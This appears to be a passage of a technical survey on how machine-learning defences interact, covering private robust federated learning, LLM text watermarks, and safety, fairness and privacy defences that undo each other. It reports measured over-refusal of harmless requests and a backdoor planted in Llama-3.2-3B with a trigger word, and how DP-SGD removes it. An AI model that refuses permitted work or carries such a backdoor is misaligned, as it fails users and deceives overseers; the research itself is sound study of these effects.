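CAF is a faster relative of SMEA. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those that lie furthest along it. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) combines CAF with noise that mostly cancels. In this method, called CafCor, each pair of participants uses a shared secret seed to generate the same noise, which one adds and the other subtracts. Each participant can also add a little independent noise. The server sees very noisy individual updates, but their average is much less noisy.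 If CAF discards a participant's update, the matching noise in its partners' updates is not cancelled and stays in the total.

In theory, the main part of CafCor's error is proportional to (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) for local noise. With 100 participants (n) and five attackers (f), the error is 6 times that of a trusted server for CafCor and 100 times for local noise. Replacing CAF with the trimmed mean would raise CafCor's error to 500 times that of a trusted server, which is worse than local noise, so the benefit of cancelling noise depends on the aggregation rule.

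The experiments used 100 participants and a network with 431,080 weights. With five attackers, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with local noise reached just over 30%. If the attackers gave their seeds to the server, participants needed more noise, and accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points. The privacy parameter ε was 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. These guarantees cover a participant's whole dataset, but an ε of 27.8 allows the inclusion of that dataset to make an outcome up to about a trillion times more likely. The honest participants also had similar data, which makes attackers easier to detect.

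A simpler step is to reduce the differences between honest updates before comparing them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust rules, includes methods that mix each update with its nearest neighbours or average updates in small groups. Averaging in groups of four would halve the noise, but ten attackers could then affect 40% of the groups, as in the SHARE example.

Systems that simply add local noise to a standard aggregation rule need careful tuning. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines privacy noise with a trimmed mean in a simulation of fraud and clinical-risk prediction, with five attackers among 20 participants. The combination roughly quadrupled the F1 score for the rarer class (a measure that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right) compared with plain or private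 averaging. The trimmed mean did even better without noise, and its advantage over averaging shrank as noise increased. The defence broke down as the share of attackers approached the share of updates that the rule trims, so the paper recommends choosing the noise level and the trimmed share together.

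## Interactions between defences in language models

Text watermarks bias a language model's choice of words in a pattern that a detector can find, so that readers can later tell that a machine wrote the text. They mark the model's output and leave its weights unchanged, unlike the backdoor watermarks that owners plant in classifiers. But a model also refuses requests, states facts and repeats memorised passages through its choice of words, so a watermark can disturb all three.

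### One step of a green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a watermarking scheme that many later ones build on. Before each step, a random number generator seeded with the preceding token splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The model then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. As *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out, this multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

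Take γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, so that e^δ is about 7.4. Suppose that a user makes a harmful request and the model would begin its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If "Sure" is green and "Sorry" is red, the probability of "Sure" becomes

(0.1 × 7.4) / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 45%

The probability of "Sure" falls to 1.5% if the colours are reversed and stays at 10% if both words have the same colour. Each of the two mixed cases occurs about 19% of the time, so the average probability of "Sure" over many random lists is 15%. An unlikely word gains more from a favourable list than it loses from an unfavourable one, so the watermark tends to make rare choices more common.

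To check a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If G of the T tokens are green, it computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A person who writes 200 tokens will use about 50 green ones. A 200-token text with 75 green tokens has a z-score of 4.1, just above a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. The watermark is harder to detect in text where each token is almost certain, such as a list of prime numbers, because a small bias rarely changes the model's choice.

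### Memorised passages and the search for training data

In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024) tested whether a watermark stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. They put half the vocabulary on the green list and added δ = 10 to the logits of green tokens, which multiplies their probabilities relative to other tokens by about 22,000.

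Such a strong bias makes exact copying very unlikely. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each correct token a probability of 90%, with the other 10% split evenly between green and red tokens. When the correct token is red, the bias cuts its probability to less than 0.1%. In a 32-token passage with half its tokens red, the bias makes an exact copy about 10⁴⁸ times less likely.

The measured effect was smaller but still large. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. They tested Llama-30B on short Wikipedia passages that were very likely in its training data. With a watermark that keeps the same green list throughout, the lowest perplexity among these passages rose to 5.1 times its original value. An increase of that size makes an exact copy of a 32-token passage 5.1³², or about 4 × 10²², times less likely.

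This effect depends mainly on the watermark's strength, and little on its pattern. Equally strong random changes to the scores raised the lowest perplexity to 5.0 times its original value. A strength of δ = 10 is very high. With δ = 2, the correct token in the illustration would still have a probability of 68% when red, a perfect copy would be only about 40 times less likely, and a model that always picks the most likely token would still recite the whole passage.

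Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on books and compared its continuations with the originals. A strong watermark made the continuations of heavily memorised books less similar to the originals. Copyright can cover close imitation as well as exact copying, so this result is more relevant than the very large ratios for verbatim text.

The same watermark makes it harder to find out whether a company trained on somebody's book. Authors can check this with membership inference, much as the owner of an image collection can use dataset inference. The usual tests measure how predictable a text is to the model. One called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text tends to contain more words to which the model assigns a very low probability. Others compare a text's perplexity with that of a lower-case copy, or with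 how far a compression program can shrink the text.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that the watermark lowered the AUC of these tests by up to 0.16, but an auditor who chose the test well would usually lose much less. On 256-word Wikipedia passages, they ran four tests that don't need a second model for comparison, and the AUC of the most accurate one fell by between 0.007 and 0.024 on each of the five models. The exception was a set of books, where the best AUC for Llama-13B fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

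An auditor who knows the green lists and δ can partly reverse the watermark's effect by dividing the probability of every green token by e^δ. The correction is approximate because softmax rescales the probabilities by a different amount at each step. It improved Min-K% in 95% of cases, by up to 0.048. For Llama-30B on 128-word passages, it raised the AUC from 0.700 to 0.731.

The conflict mainly affects outsiders. The company adds the watermark after the model has computed its scores, so it can always run the test on the original scores, and a court could order it to do so. An author who sees only the watermarked probabilities has to ask the company for the lists. But a lower AUC slightly benefits people who want their own records to stay hidden.

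### What watermarks do to safety training

Developers train chat models to tell the truth, refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested how well this training survives two watermarks, first on four models with up to 8 billion weights and then on three larger ones. One was the green-list scheme. The other, the Gumbel watermark, doesn't change the average probability of any word. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the largest value of

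r^(1/p)

where p is the word's probability. If "Sorry" has p = 0.9 and r = 0.3, its value is 0.26. If "Sure" has p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, its value is 0.35, so the model picks "Sure". Over many random keys, "Sure" wins exactly 10% of the time. The chosen words tend to have high numbers, which is what the detector looks for.

Both watermarks made all four smaller models less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the green-list watermark had a larger effect. Another language model graded the answers.

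Watermarking affected safety differently across models. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions and gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% with green lists and 3.9% with the Gumbel watermark. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused more questions of every kind. Its refusals of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), rose by 14.2% with green lists and 43.5% with the Gumbel watermark. This would look like an improvement if only unsafe answers were counted.

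Verma and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' safety training and to how they represent words. The Gumbel result suggests another cause. A scheme that leaves every word's average probability unchanged shouldn't make refusals more common, at least at the start of a reply. But that average is taken over many keys, and an operator may use only one. Chat software puts the same formatting tokens before every reply, so if the scheme's pseudorandom numbers depend only on the last few tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure" each get the same number at the start of every conversation. One unlucky key could then shift the results of a whole benchmark. In a green-list scheme, the key would fix the first word's colour in the same way. Repeating the tests with several keys would show how much of the effect is due to chance. If much of it is, an operator could reject a bad key.

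The size of the effect also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Verma and colleagues ran most tests at 1.0 and found appreciable damage above 0.6. Many services use about 0.7, so the effect may be weaker for their users than in most of the tests.

Alignment Resampling is a way to offset the drop in reply quality that a watermark can cause. The model generates several watermarked replies to each request, and a separate reward model, which scores replies for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, picks the best one. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two replies scores on average 0.56σ above the mean, which is enough to offset a watermark that lowers the mean score by up to that amount. With n replies, the gain grows roughly with √(log n).

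When the best of four replies was chosen, all four watermarked models were at least about as truthful as they had been without a watermark, and they gave fewer unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. This comparison favours the watermarked models, because the unwatermarked ones wrote only one reply. Choosing the best of four would improve those models too, so the watermark still worsens the results for an operator who can generate four replies. The Gumbel watermark gives the same reply every time for a given prompt and key, so Verma and colleagues had to add some randomness to its choice of word. With that change, it no longer guarantees that average probabilities stay the same.

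The repair barely affected detection. The largest change was for Qwen2.5-14B with green lists, where the share of watermarked texts the detector missed rose from 6.1% to 7.6%. But these detectors flagged 4% to 10% of unwatermarked texts, with or without the repair. A university that wanted to avoid false accusations would need a much stricter threshold, and the results don't show how the repair would affect detection at that threshold.

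### Side effects of safety, fairness and privacy defences

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines defences that change the weights of a finished model. Its framework, CrossRiskEval, applies one defence and measures the risks that defence was not designed to address. In the controlled part of the study, six defences were applied to each of three models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

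- **Safety:** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the safe one. Safe Unlearning tries to erase harmful knowledge.
- **Fairness:** Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotypes. Task-vector editing counteracts a change in the weights that is associated with bias.
- **Privacy:** Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the model less likely to produce the content it should forget. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representation of that content.

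Meng and colleagues included a defended model only if the defence reduced its target risk about as much as its inventors had reported. They chose the models without looking at the other risks, so they could not favour models with dramatic side effects. They also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and no score fell by more than 2.4 percentage points.

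They then ran the tests below, except those for the risk that the defence targeted. A higher score always means more risk.

| Risk | Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse | share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | share of harmless requests it refuses |
| Safety | Toxicity | average toxicity of its replies |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | error rate in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
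| Fairness | Bias agreement | share of stereotyped statements it agrees with |
| Fairness | Bias query | share of stereotyped questions it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | distance from people's judgements about privacy |
| Privacy | Privacy query | share of requests for private information it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | share of answers that reveal a real email address |

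Each of the 18 defended models has six such scores, which makes 108 comparisons. Meng and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the original score. They left out of their totals 11 comparisons in which the original score was at most 0.05 and the change was below 0.05, because a trivial change to such a low score can be a very large percentage. Of the other 97 comparisons, 79 showed a statistically significant change, 42 for the worse and 37 for the better.

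| Type of defence | Significantly worse | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

Many of these changes are small. Of the 97 scores, ten rose by more than 0.10 and eight fell by more than that. This threshold is equivalent to the 10 points that Szyller and Asokan allow for accuracy. Task-vector editing caused five of the ten large increases. The significance test compared five runs of each model with different random choices of words, but the defence was trained only once. A significant result therefore shows that this particular model changed, but training it again with the same defence might give a different result.

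Two defences with the same goal can have very different side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, DPO lowered the privacy-query score by 33.5%, while Safe Unlearning raised it by more than 200%. Only the increase matters in absolute terms. The undefended model answered 2.4% of requests for private information, the DPO model 1.6% and the Safe Unlearning model 31%, about 13 times the original rate. Meng and colleagues left the 33.5% drop out of their totals, along with other changes from low baselines.

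Of the two privacy defences, NPO raised the share of harmful requests answered by Llama-3.2-1B from 37% to 50%, while RMU lowered it to 34%.

Some of the improvements probably occur because the safety defence makes the model refuse more of everything. This improves the scores for misuse, bias query and privacy query, which all count how often the model fails to refuse. A model that refuses direct requests can still leak private information. Mistral refused every direct request for private information both before and after Safe Unlearning. But when testers gave it a few real names and addresses and asked it to continue the pattern, the share of correct email addresses was 34% before Safe Unlearning and 54% after.

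That model was one of 14 that the defences' inventors had published themselves. In this group, 41 of 69 comparisons showed a significant increase in risk and only 8 a decrease. One of the 14, trained using DP-SGD with ε = 8, answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the same model trained without DP-SGD.

Any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so the defences might not be the cause. Meng and colleagues checked this in four cases by training the original model on school mathematics problems for a similar number of steps.

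| Model and defence | Affected risk | Change with the defence | Change with mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35% | −6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +36% | +10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +20% | −13% |
| Gemma-2-2B, task vector | Misuse | +56% | +20% |

Further training alone might explain about a third of the increase in two cases and none of it in the other two. However, the control used mathematics problems, which are quite unlike the text these defences use, so further training on more similar text might explain more of the increase.

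### Neurons that affect two risks

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. For each risk, they ranked neurons by how strongly they affected a word that signals it, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, and kept the top 0.3% to 2.2%. They then selected the neurons that were on the lists for both the risk a defence targets and the risk it affects as a side effect, and turned each one up and down. Turning some of them up lowered one risk and raised the other, so a defence that uses these neurons to reduce its target risk will tend to increase the other.

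Each of the seven cases studied had between 30 and 185 such neurons. NPO on Llama-3.2-1B had 83, out of about 131,000. The defence had raised the probability of the risky word from 24% to 31%, and resetting the 83 neurons to their original activity brought it back to 24%. Resetting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. In the other four cases where the risk increased, resetting the neurons reversed between 22% and 84% of the increase, so these neurons are usually only part of the cause.

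Freezing the weights attached to these neurons while the defence trains the rest reduces the unwanted increase in risk. With NPO, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B answered rose from 37% to 42% with freezing, compared with 50% without it. Across five cases, freezing removed at least 35% of the increase, and in one case it lowered the risk below its original level. All five defences still met their targets. But a developer has to find the neurons separately for each pair of risks, and preventing an increase in one risk might make a third worse. The published results for the frozen models cover only the target risk, one affected risk and general knowledge.

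### Two defences on one language model

CrossRiskEval applies only one defence to each model, so it measures unintended interactions rather than conflicts between defences. It shows that NPO can make a model answer harmful requests more often, but not whether NPO would undo a safety defence that a developer had just added. Verma and colleagues come closer to testing a conflict, because they added the watermark to models that already had safety training. Tests that deliberately apply two defences to one language model are rarer.

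In an early related study, *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of unlearning, compression and editing (changing individual facts that a model has learned). Only unlearning is clearly a defence. The outcome can depend heavily on the choice of method. When they combined edits with the unlearning method RMU, at least 96% of the edits worked, whichever was applied first. With gradient difference, another unlearning method, the success rate was between 32% and 53% in the worse order.

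General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In one combination of editing and compression, edit success differed by 24 percentage points depending on which was applied first, while the MMLU score was the same.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, stacked defences directly, using five of the six from CrossRiskEval and replacing Safe Unlearning with continuous adversarial training (CAT). CAT alters the numbers that represent the words of a harmful prompt, rather than pixels, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

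They first taught six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, facts about invented authors, so that the privacy defences had something to remove. They then applied every ordered pair of defences that target different risks, which gave 144 combinations. To measure the damage, they used the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one undoes:

(risk after both − risk after the first) / (original risk − risk after the first)

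On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, 46.7% of a set of harmful prompts still worked after DPO. Adding NPO raised this to 51.0%, undoing 23% of DPO's benefit. NPO still protected privacy as intended, so a developer who tested only privacy would have missed the loss in safety.

The second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first defence in 57 of the 144 combinations. This count includes losses of any size, down to 0.04% of the first defence's benefit. The second defence undid more than a tenth of that benefit in 31 of the 57 combinations, and more than half in ten.

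The most consistent conflict was between fairness and adversarial training. When CAT was applied after a fairness defence, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 combinations, with an average of 48%. CAT also accounted for seven of the ten cases in which the earlier defence lost more than half its benefit. Privacy protections were the most durable, with conflicts in only 9 of the 48 combinations that began with one.

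Most other pairs gave mixed results. Adding NPO after DPO undid 70% of the safety benefit on Gemma-2-2B, but made the larger Gemma-7B even safer. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't separate the effect of the model from chance. The pattern for CAT is more convincing because it held for six models and two fairness defences. The percentages can also mislead when the first defence did little. On Qwen2.5-7B, task-vector editing reduced the safety risk by nearly three times as much as DPO had, perhaps mainly because DPO had barely worked.

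Their explanation again concerns the model's internal activity, but in whole layers instead of single neurons. They averaged a layer's activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with safety risk, and they found similar directions for privacy and fairness. The first defence shifts the model's activity along its direction by a, and the second then shifts it along the same direction by b. If a and b have opposite signs, the second shift counteracts the first.

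This rule held in all 11 selected combinations. The second shift opposed the first in the eight cases where protection fell and agreed with it in the three where it didn't. But the size of the opposing shift poorly predicted how much protection was lost. The smaller Gemma lost 70% of its safety benefit with hardly any opposing shift, while one Qwen model had a large opposing shift and lost less than 5% of its privacy benefit.

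Their repair trains the second defence with an added penalty for pushing back:

loss of the second defence + λ · Σ max(0, −ab)² / Σ a²

The sums run over a batch of prompts that test the first risk, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When a and b have the same sign, −ab is negative and the penalty is zero, so the second defence can still strengthen the first. The full method adds up a weighted penalty over several layers.

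Meng and colleagues tried this on six of the conflicts, with these results:

| Model | First defence → second | Benefit undone without the repair | Benefit undone with it | Second defence's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO → RMU | 31% | −5% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO → NPO | 23% | −43% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO → NPO | 70% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-7B | CAT → NPO | 22% | −44% | 100.0% |
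| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO → CAT | 5% | 0% | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unbias → CAT | 53% | −8% | 100.9% |

A negative figure means that the first risk fell further. These results are very good, but they cover six hand-picked conflicts with one training run each, and only one involves CAT undoing a fairness defence. To measure a, the method also needs the model as it was before the first defence. A company that buys a model with safety training built in may not be able to get that earlier version.

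## Predicting which defences will conflict

Meng and colleagues had to train and test 144 combinations of six defences and six models. Few developers have the resources to do that, so even an imperfect way of predicting conflicts would be useful. In the survey *SoK*, Duddu and colleagues explain the side effects of defences by how models learn from their training data. Def\Con, a later method by two of the same researchers and Rui Zhang, instead uses a few yes-or-no questions about each pair of defences.

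### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

The survey conjectures that a defence changes how far a model overfits or memorises its training data, and that attacks exploit both overfitting and memorisation. For example, developers remove outliers from the training data to get rid of malicious records, but this also removes the unusual records that the model had memorised most. After retraining, the model memorises other records instead, which makes membership inference against them easier.

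Overfitting and memorisation often occur together, but either can occur alone. Duddu and colleagues trained a model on artificial data and found that it was as accurate on new records as on its training records, but had still memorised some of the training records. This happened because the two classes lay close together in the training set.

They name eight factors that influence overfitting, memorisation or both. To predict a side effect, a user looks up how each factor varies with the strength of the defence and with the success of the attack. If strength and success both rise as the factor increases, or both fall, that factor suggests that the defence makes the attack easier. If one rises and the other falls, it suggests that the defence makes the attack harder. The table applies this method to adversarial training and membership inference.

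| Factor | Adversarial training works better with | Membership inference works better with | Implied effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | more records | fewer records | less |
| Length of the tail (classes with few records) | shorter tail | longer tail | less |
| Number of input attributes | no entry | no entry | none |
| Preference for stable features, which still predict the label when the data changes | stronger preference | weaker preference | less |
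| Smoothness of the training objective | smoother | no entry | none |
| Differences in the model's outputs between datasets, groups or models | larger differences | larger differences | more |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | greater distance | smaller distance | less |
| Size of the model | larger | larger | more |

Four factors imply less leakage and two imply more, yet experiments found that adversarial training increases leakage. When factors disagree, the user has to choose the dominant one rather than count them, and Duddu and colleagues suggest output differences for most attacks that extract private information. That choice gives the right answer here, but it is hardly a prediction, because membership inference detects output differences and the source cited for this entry is one of the two studies cited for the increase in leakage.

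### Two predictions and their tests

Interactions that nobody had studied are a fairer test. The survey lists 14, and Duddu and colleagues tested two for which they already had code. Both experiments used a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

One prediction was that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct people's data, because a fair model's outputs differ less between groups and should therefore reveal less to an attacker. During fairness training, a second network learned to predict each person's race and sex from the model's output, while the model learned to prevent this. Before training, one sex received the favourable prediction 30% as often as the other, and afterwards 91% as often. Accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. The error in the attacker's reconstructions rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted.

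That was with 10 attributes per person. With 20 or 30, the attack did about equally badly against the fair and the ordinary model. Duddu and colleagues had expected this too, because extra attributes make reconstruction harder anyway.

Memorisation may have nothing to do with the result. The attacker reconstructed records from the model's predictions about people who were not in its training set. A model can't have memorised records it wasn't trained on, so the experiment probably measured how much a prediction reveals about its input.

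The other prediction was that explanations would make distribution inference easier, where an attacker tries to learn something about the training set as a whole. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% of the training records or some other share. For most shares, attacks using any of three explanation methods did better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

Larger models leaked more. When the alternative share was 10%, attacks on the explanation method Integrated Gradients were right 48% of the time for a model with 5,762 weights and 70% of the time for one with 733,314. Both models fitted their training data almost perfectly and were about equally accurate on new records, so overfitting can't explain the difference. This is the survey's best evidence that memorisation matters separately from overfitting.

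More attributes seemed to reduce the leak, again as predicted. Accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 66% with 25 and 50% with 35. But the 70% in the model-size experiment came from a model with 42 attributes, since the published weight counts fit only networks with 42 inputs. Either the trend reverses after 35 attributes or the two experiments differed in some other way.

The comparison with random guessing also does not establish whether explanations add to the risk. It shows that explanations reveal something about the training set, but predictions alone might reveal as much. Testing this would have required an attack on a model that releases only its predictions.

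### What the explanation does not cover

Duddu and colleagues say that their guideline has too few factors for several interactions involving poisoning, outlier removal or stolen models. For instance, it can't confidently predict whether differential privacy helps against poisoned data or whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. Explanations and adversarial examples have no factor in common.

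The survey's factors can also miss fairness problems. Adversarial training and DP-SGD can both make a model less accurate for minority groups, but the survey's factor for rare data counts records per class, and a demographic minority may be spread across all the classes.

Even where the factors apply, the table shows only correlations. It associates larger training sets with less leakage, but a developer who enlarges the training set for that reason is assuming a causal effect that the survey does not establish. For adversarial training and attribute inference, two shared factors suggested a lower risk, but Duddu and colleagues thought differences between groups would probably determine the effect, and didn't know whether these would raise or lower the risk. Waheed and colleagues later found no consistent effect. They concluded that interactions depend so much on the data, model and settings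 that developers have to measure them directly.

The account also covers only one defence and one risk at a time. A developer could extend it to pairs by rejecting any defence that increases a risk another defence targets, but this would reject pairs that work. For example, explanations make models easier to copy, which is the risk watermarking targets, but they don't damage the watermark.

### Joint training or different stages

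Researchers have mostly combined defences in one of two ways. Joint optimisation builds both into a single training objective, typically in the form

minimise over θ: ordinary loss + λ₁ · (penalty for the first risk) + λ₂ · (penalty for the second risk)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each protection counts. The category also includes changes to the training algorithm itself, such as private adversarial training and changes meant to improve fairness. DP-SGD tends to harm small groups more because clipping distorts their gradients, so several methods use different clipping lengths. Adversarial training can also leave small groups less protected, so some versions give those groups more weight.

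Joint optimisation can resolve conflicts that applying defences separately can't, but usually by trading one protection against another or against accuracy. Each pair of defences needs its own design and search for good weights. Trying five values for each of two weights takes 25 training runs, and a third weight raises that to 125. The method also can't include fingerprints or explanation tools in their usual form, because neither involves training. Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that extended it beyond two defences.

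The alternative is to leave the defences unchanged and apply them at different stages. The strict form of this different-stages rule, proposed in 2023, holds that two defences work together if they act at different stages, such as before and during training, but not if they share a stage. The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss conflicts. A backdoor watermark is added to the data before training and DP-SGD acts during training, so the two should work together under the rule, yet Szyller and Asokan found that they conflict.

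### Def\Con's questions

Def\Con keeps the three stages and adds two reasons why a later defence might undo an earlier one. The user answers these questions in order:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict none.
3. Does the first defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, predict no conflict. If so, go to question 4.
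4. Does the second defence remove that weakness, either deliberately or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict none.

Question 2 is based on the fact that networks tend to forget earlier training when later training changes all their weights. Adversarial training, DP-SGD, fairness training and pruning (deleting some of the weights) all count as changes to the whole model. Adding a watermark to some of the images and falsifying a few answers count as local changes. Fingerprints and explanations don't change the model.

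When a backdoor watermark is followed by DP-SGD, the two defences act at different stages, so the user goes to question 3. Because the watermark relies on a backdoor, the user then goes to question 4. DP-SGD suppresses backdoors as a side effect, so Def\Con predicts a conflict, which matches the experiments.

Radioactive data followed by DP-SGD gets the same answers, so a conflict is predicted again, but Szyller and Asokan found that the mark survived. Duddu and colleagues explain the wrong prediction by arguing that, to the model, radioactive images resemble the rest of the data, so DP-SGD doesn't suppress them as it suppresses outliers such as a stop sign labelled "frog". This is compatible with Szyller and Asokan's explanation that the marked images reinforce one another.

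A more basic difficulty is that question 4 doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer, even for one kind of backdoor. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, while training it to judge whether film reviews were positive. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave every altered text the same label. The table shows how often the model then gave that label to new texts containing the word.

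| Marked texts | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD removed the backdoor when 67 texts carried it and had almost no effect on it when 3,367 did. A user would therefore answer question 4 with "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. Changing the privacy budget between ε = 1 and ε = 8 made little difference to these results.

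This matters for the watermark that Duddu and colleagues used in their experiments, a white patch on a tenth of the training images, or 6,000 images in Fashion-MNIST. They took their conclusion about combining backdoor watermarks with DP-SGD from the earlier experiment with 100 unrelated pictures and did not retest it with the patch. The patch might well survive DP-SGD, although a small image classifier could behave differently from a pretrained language model.

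### The score on eight known pairs

The accuracies that Duddu and colleagues quote in their abstract, 90% on known pairs and 86% on new ones, are balanced accuracies. This measure averages the share of working pairs that a method approves and the share of conflicts that it detects:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

A true positive (TP) is a working pair that the method predicts will work, and a true negative (TN) is a conflict that it detects. A false positive (FP) is a conflict that it misses, and a false negative (FN) is a working pair that it predicts will conflict. The published results for the eight known pairs are as follows.

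| First defence → second | Published result | Different-stages rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair data → private data | works | conflict | works |
| Adversarial training → dataset inference | works | works | works |
| DP-SGD → dataset inference | works | works | works |
| DP-SGD → explanations | works | works | works |
| Radioactive data → DP-SGD | works | works | conflict |
| Backdoor watermark → adversarial training | conflict | works | conflict |
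| Radioactive data → adversarial training | conflict | works | conflict |
| Backdoor watermark → DP-SGD | conflict | works | conflict |

Def\Con has 4 true positives, 3 true negatives, no false positives and 1 false negative, which gives a balanced accuracy of ½ · (4/5 + 3/3) = 90%. The different-stages rule has 4 true positives, no true negatives, 3 false positives and 1 false negative, which gives ½ · (4/5 + 0/3) = 40%. The rule is a weak baseline, because approving every pair would score 50%.

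Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using the same literature that supplied these eight results, so 90% is closer to a training score than a test score. With so few pairs, a change in one result could also shift the score noticeably, and two of the correct predictions are doubtful.

In the first pair, both defences act before training, so the prediction depends on question 2. The paper classes the changes as local when making its prediction, but elsewhere gives fair and private data as examples of changes to the whole dataset. By that classification, Def\Con wrongly predicts a conflict, which lowers its score to 80%.

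The prediction for backdoor watermarks and adversarial training is also doubtful. The watermark survived in Szyller and Asokan's experiment, so a user who based their answer to question 4 on that result would predict no conflict. Correcting both predictions leaves ½ · (3/5 + 2/3) = 63%.

### Thirty new pairs

The new experiments are a better test because their results could not have influenced the design. Duddu and colleagues trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace with 30 pairs of defences drawn from a set of eleven, and repeated each experiment five times. They counted a conflict if either defence did worse than it did alone on either dataset.

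Of the 30 pairs, 22 worked and eight conflicted. Def\Con correctly classified all 22 working pairs and five of the eight conflicts, so its balanced accuracy was ½ · (22/22 + 5/8) = 81%. The different-stages rule correctly classified 16 of the working pairs and none of the conflicts, which gives 36%.

Duddu and colleagues obtained the 86% figure after adjusting the defences' settings and resolving one conflict that Def\Con had missed. They compare it with 36%, the different-stages rule's score before this correction. With the same correction, the rule scores 37%, so the mismatch barely affects the comparison.

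All five conflicts that Def\Con detected pair a watermark made from a backdoor with fine-tuning or pruning designed to remove backdoors. In most of these experiments, the owner's watermark and the attacker's backdoor used the same white patch. In these cases the two defences could not both succeed, because the watermark works only if the model responds to the patch, which the other defence is meant to prevent. When a model watermark was combined with fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, watermark accuracy and the attack success rate were both 10.18%.

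Def\Con missed the other three conflicts, none of which was between a backdoor watermark and a defence that removes backdoors. In 19 of the 30 pairs, at least one defence was an explanation tool, a fingerprint or DAWN, which plants wrong answers in a service's replies. None of these changes the owner's model, so most such pairs had little chance of conflicting.

The questions about stages also made no difference, since starting at question 3 would have produced the same prediction for all 30 new pairs and all eight known ones. In practice, the experiments tested only the idea that a defence that removes a weakness will disable another defence that relies on that weakness. Developers would be sensible to check for this, but a pair that passes could still conflict in other ways.

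### The conflicts it missed

Fairness training followed by dataset inference was one of the missed conflicts. On UTKFace, the fingerprint's p-value was 0.68, far above the 0.05 cut-off, and no setting Duddu and colleagues tried brought it below. They suspect that fairness training moves the decision boundary, which is used to measure the fingerprint. Def\Con couldn't have caught this conflict because the first defence damaged the second, and its questions cover only damage by the second defence to the first.

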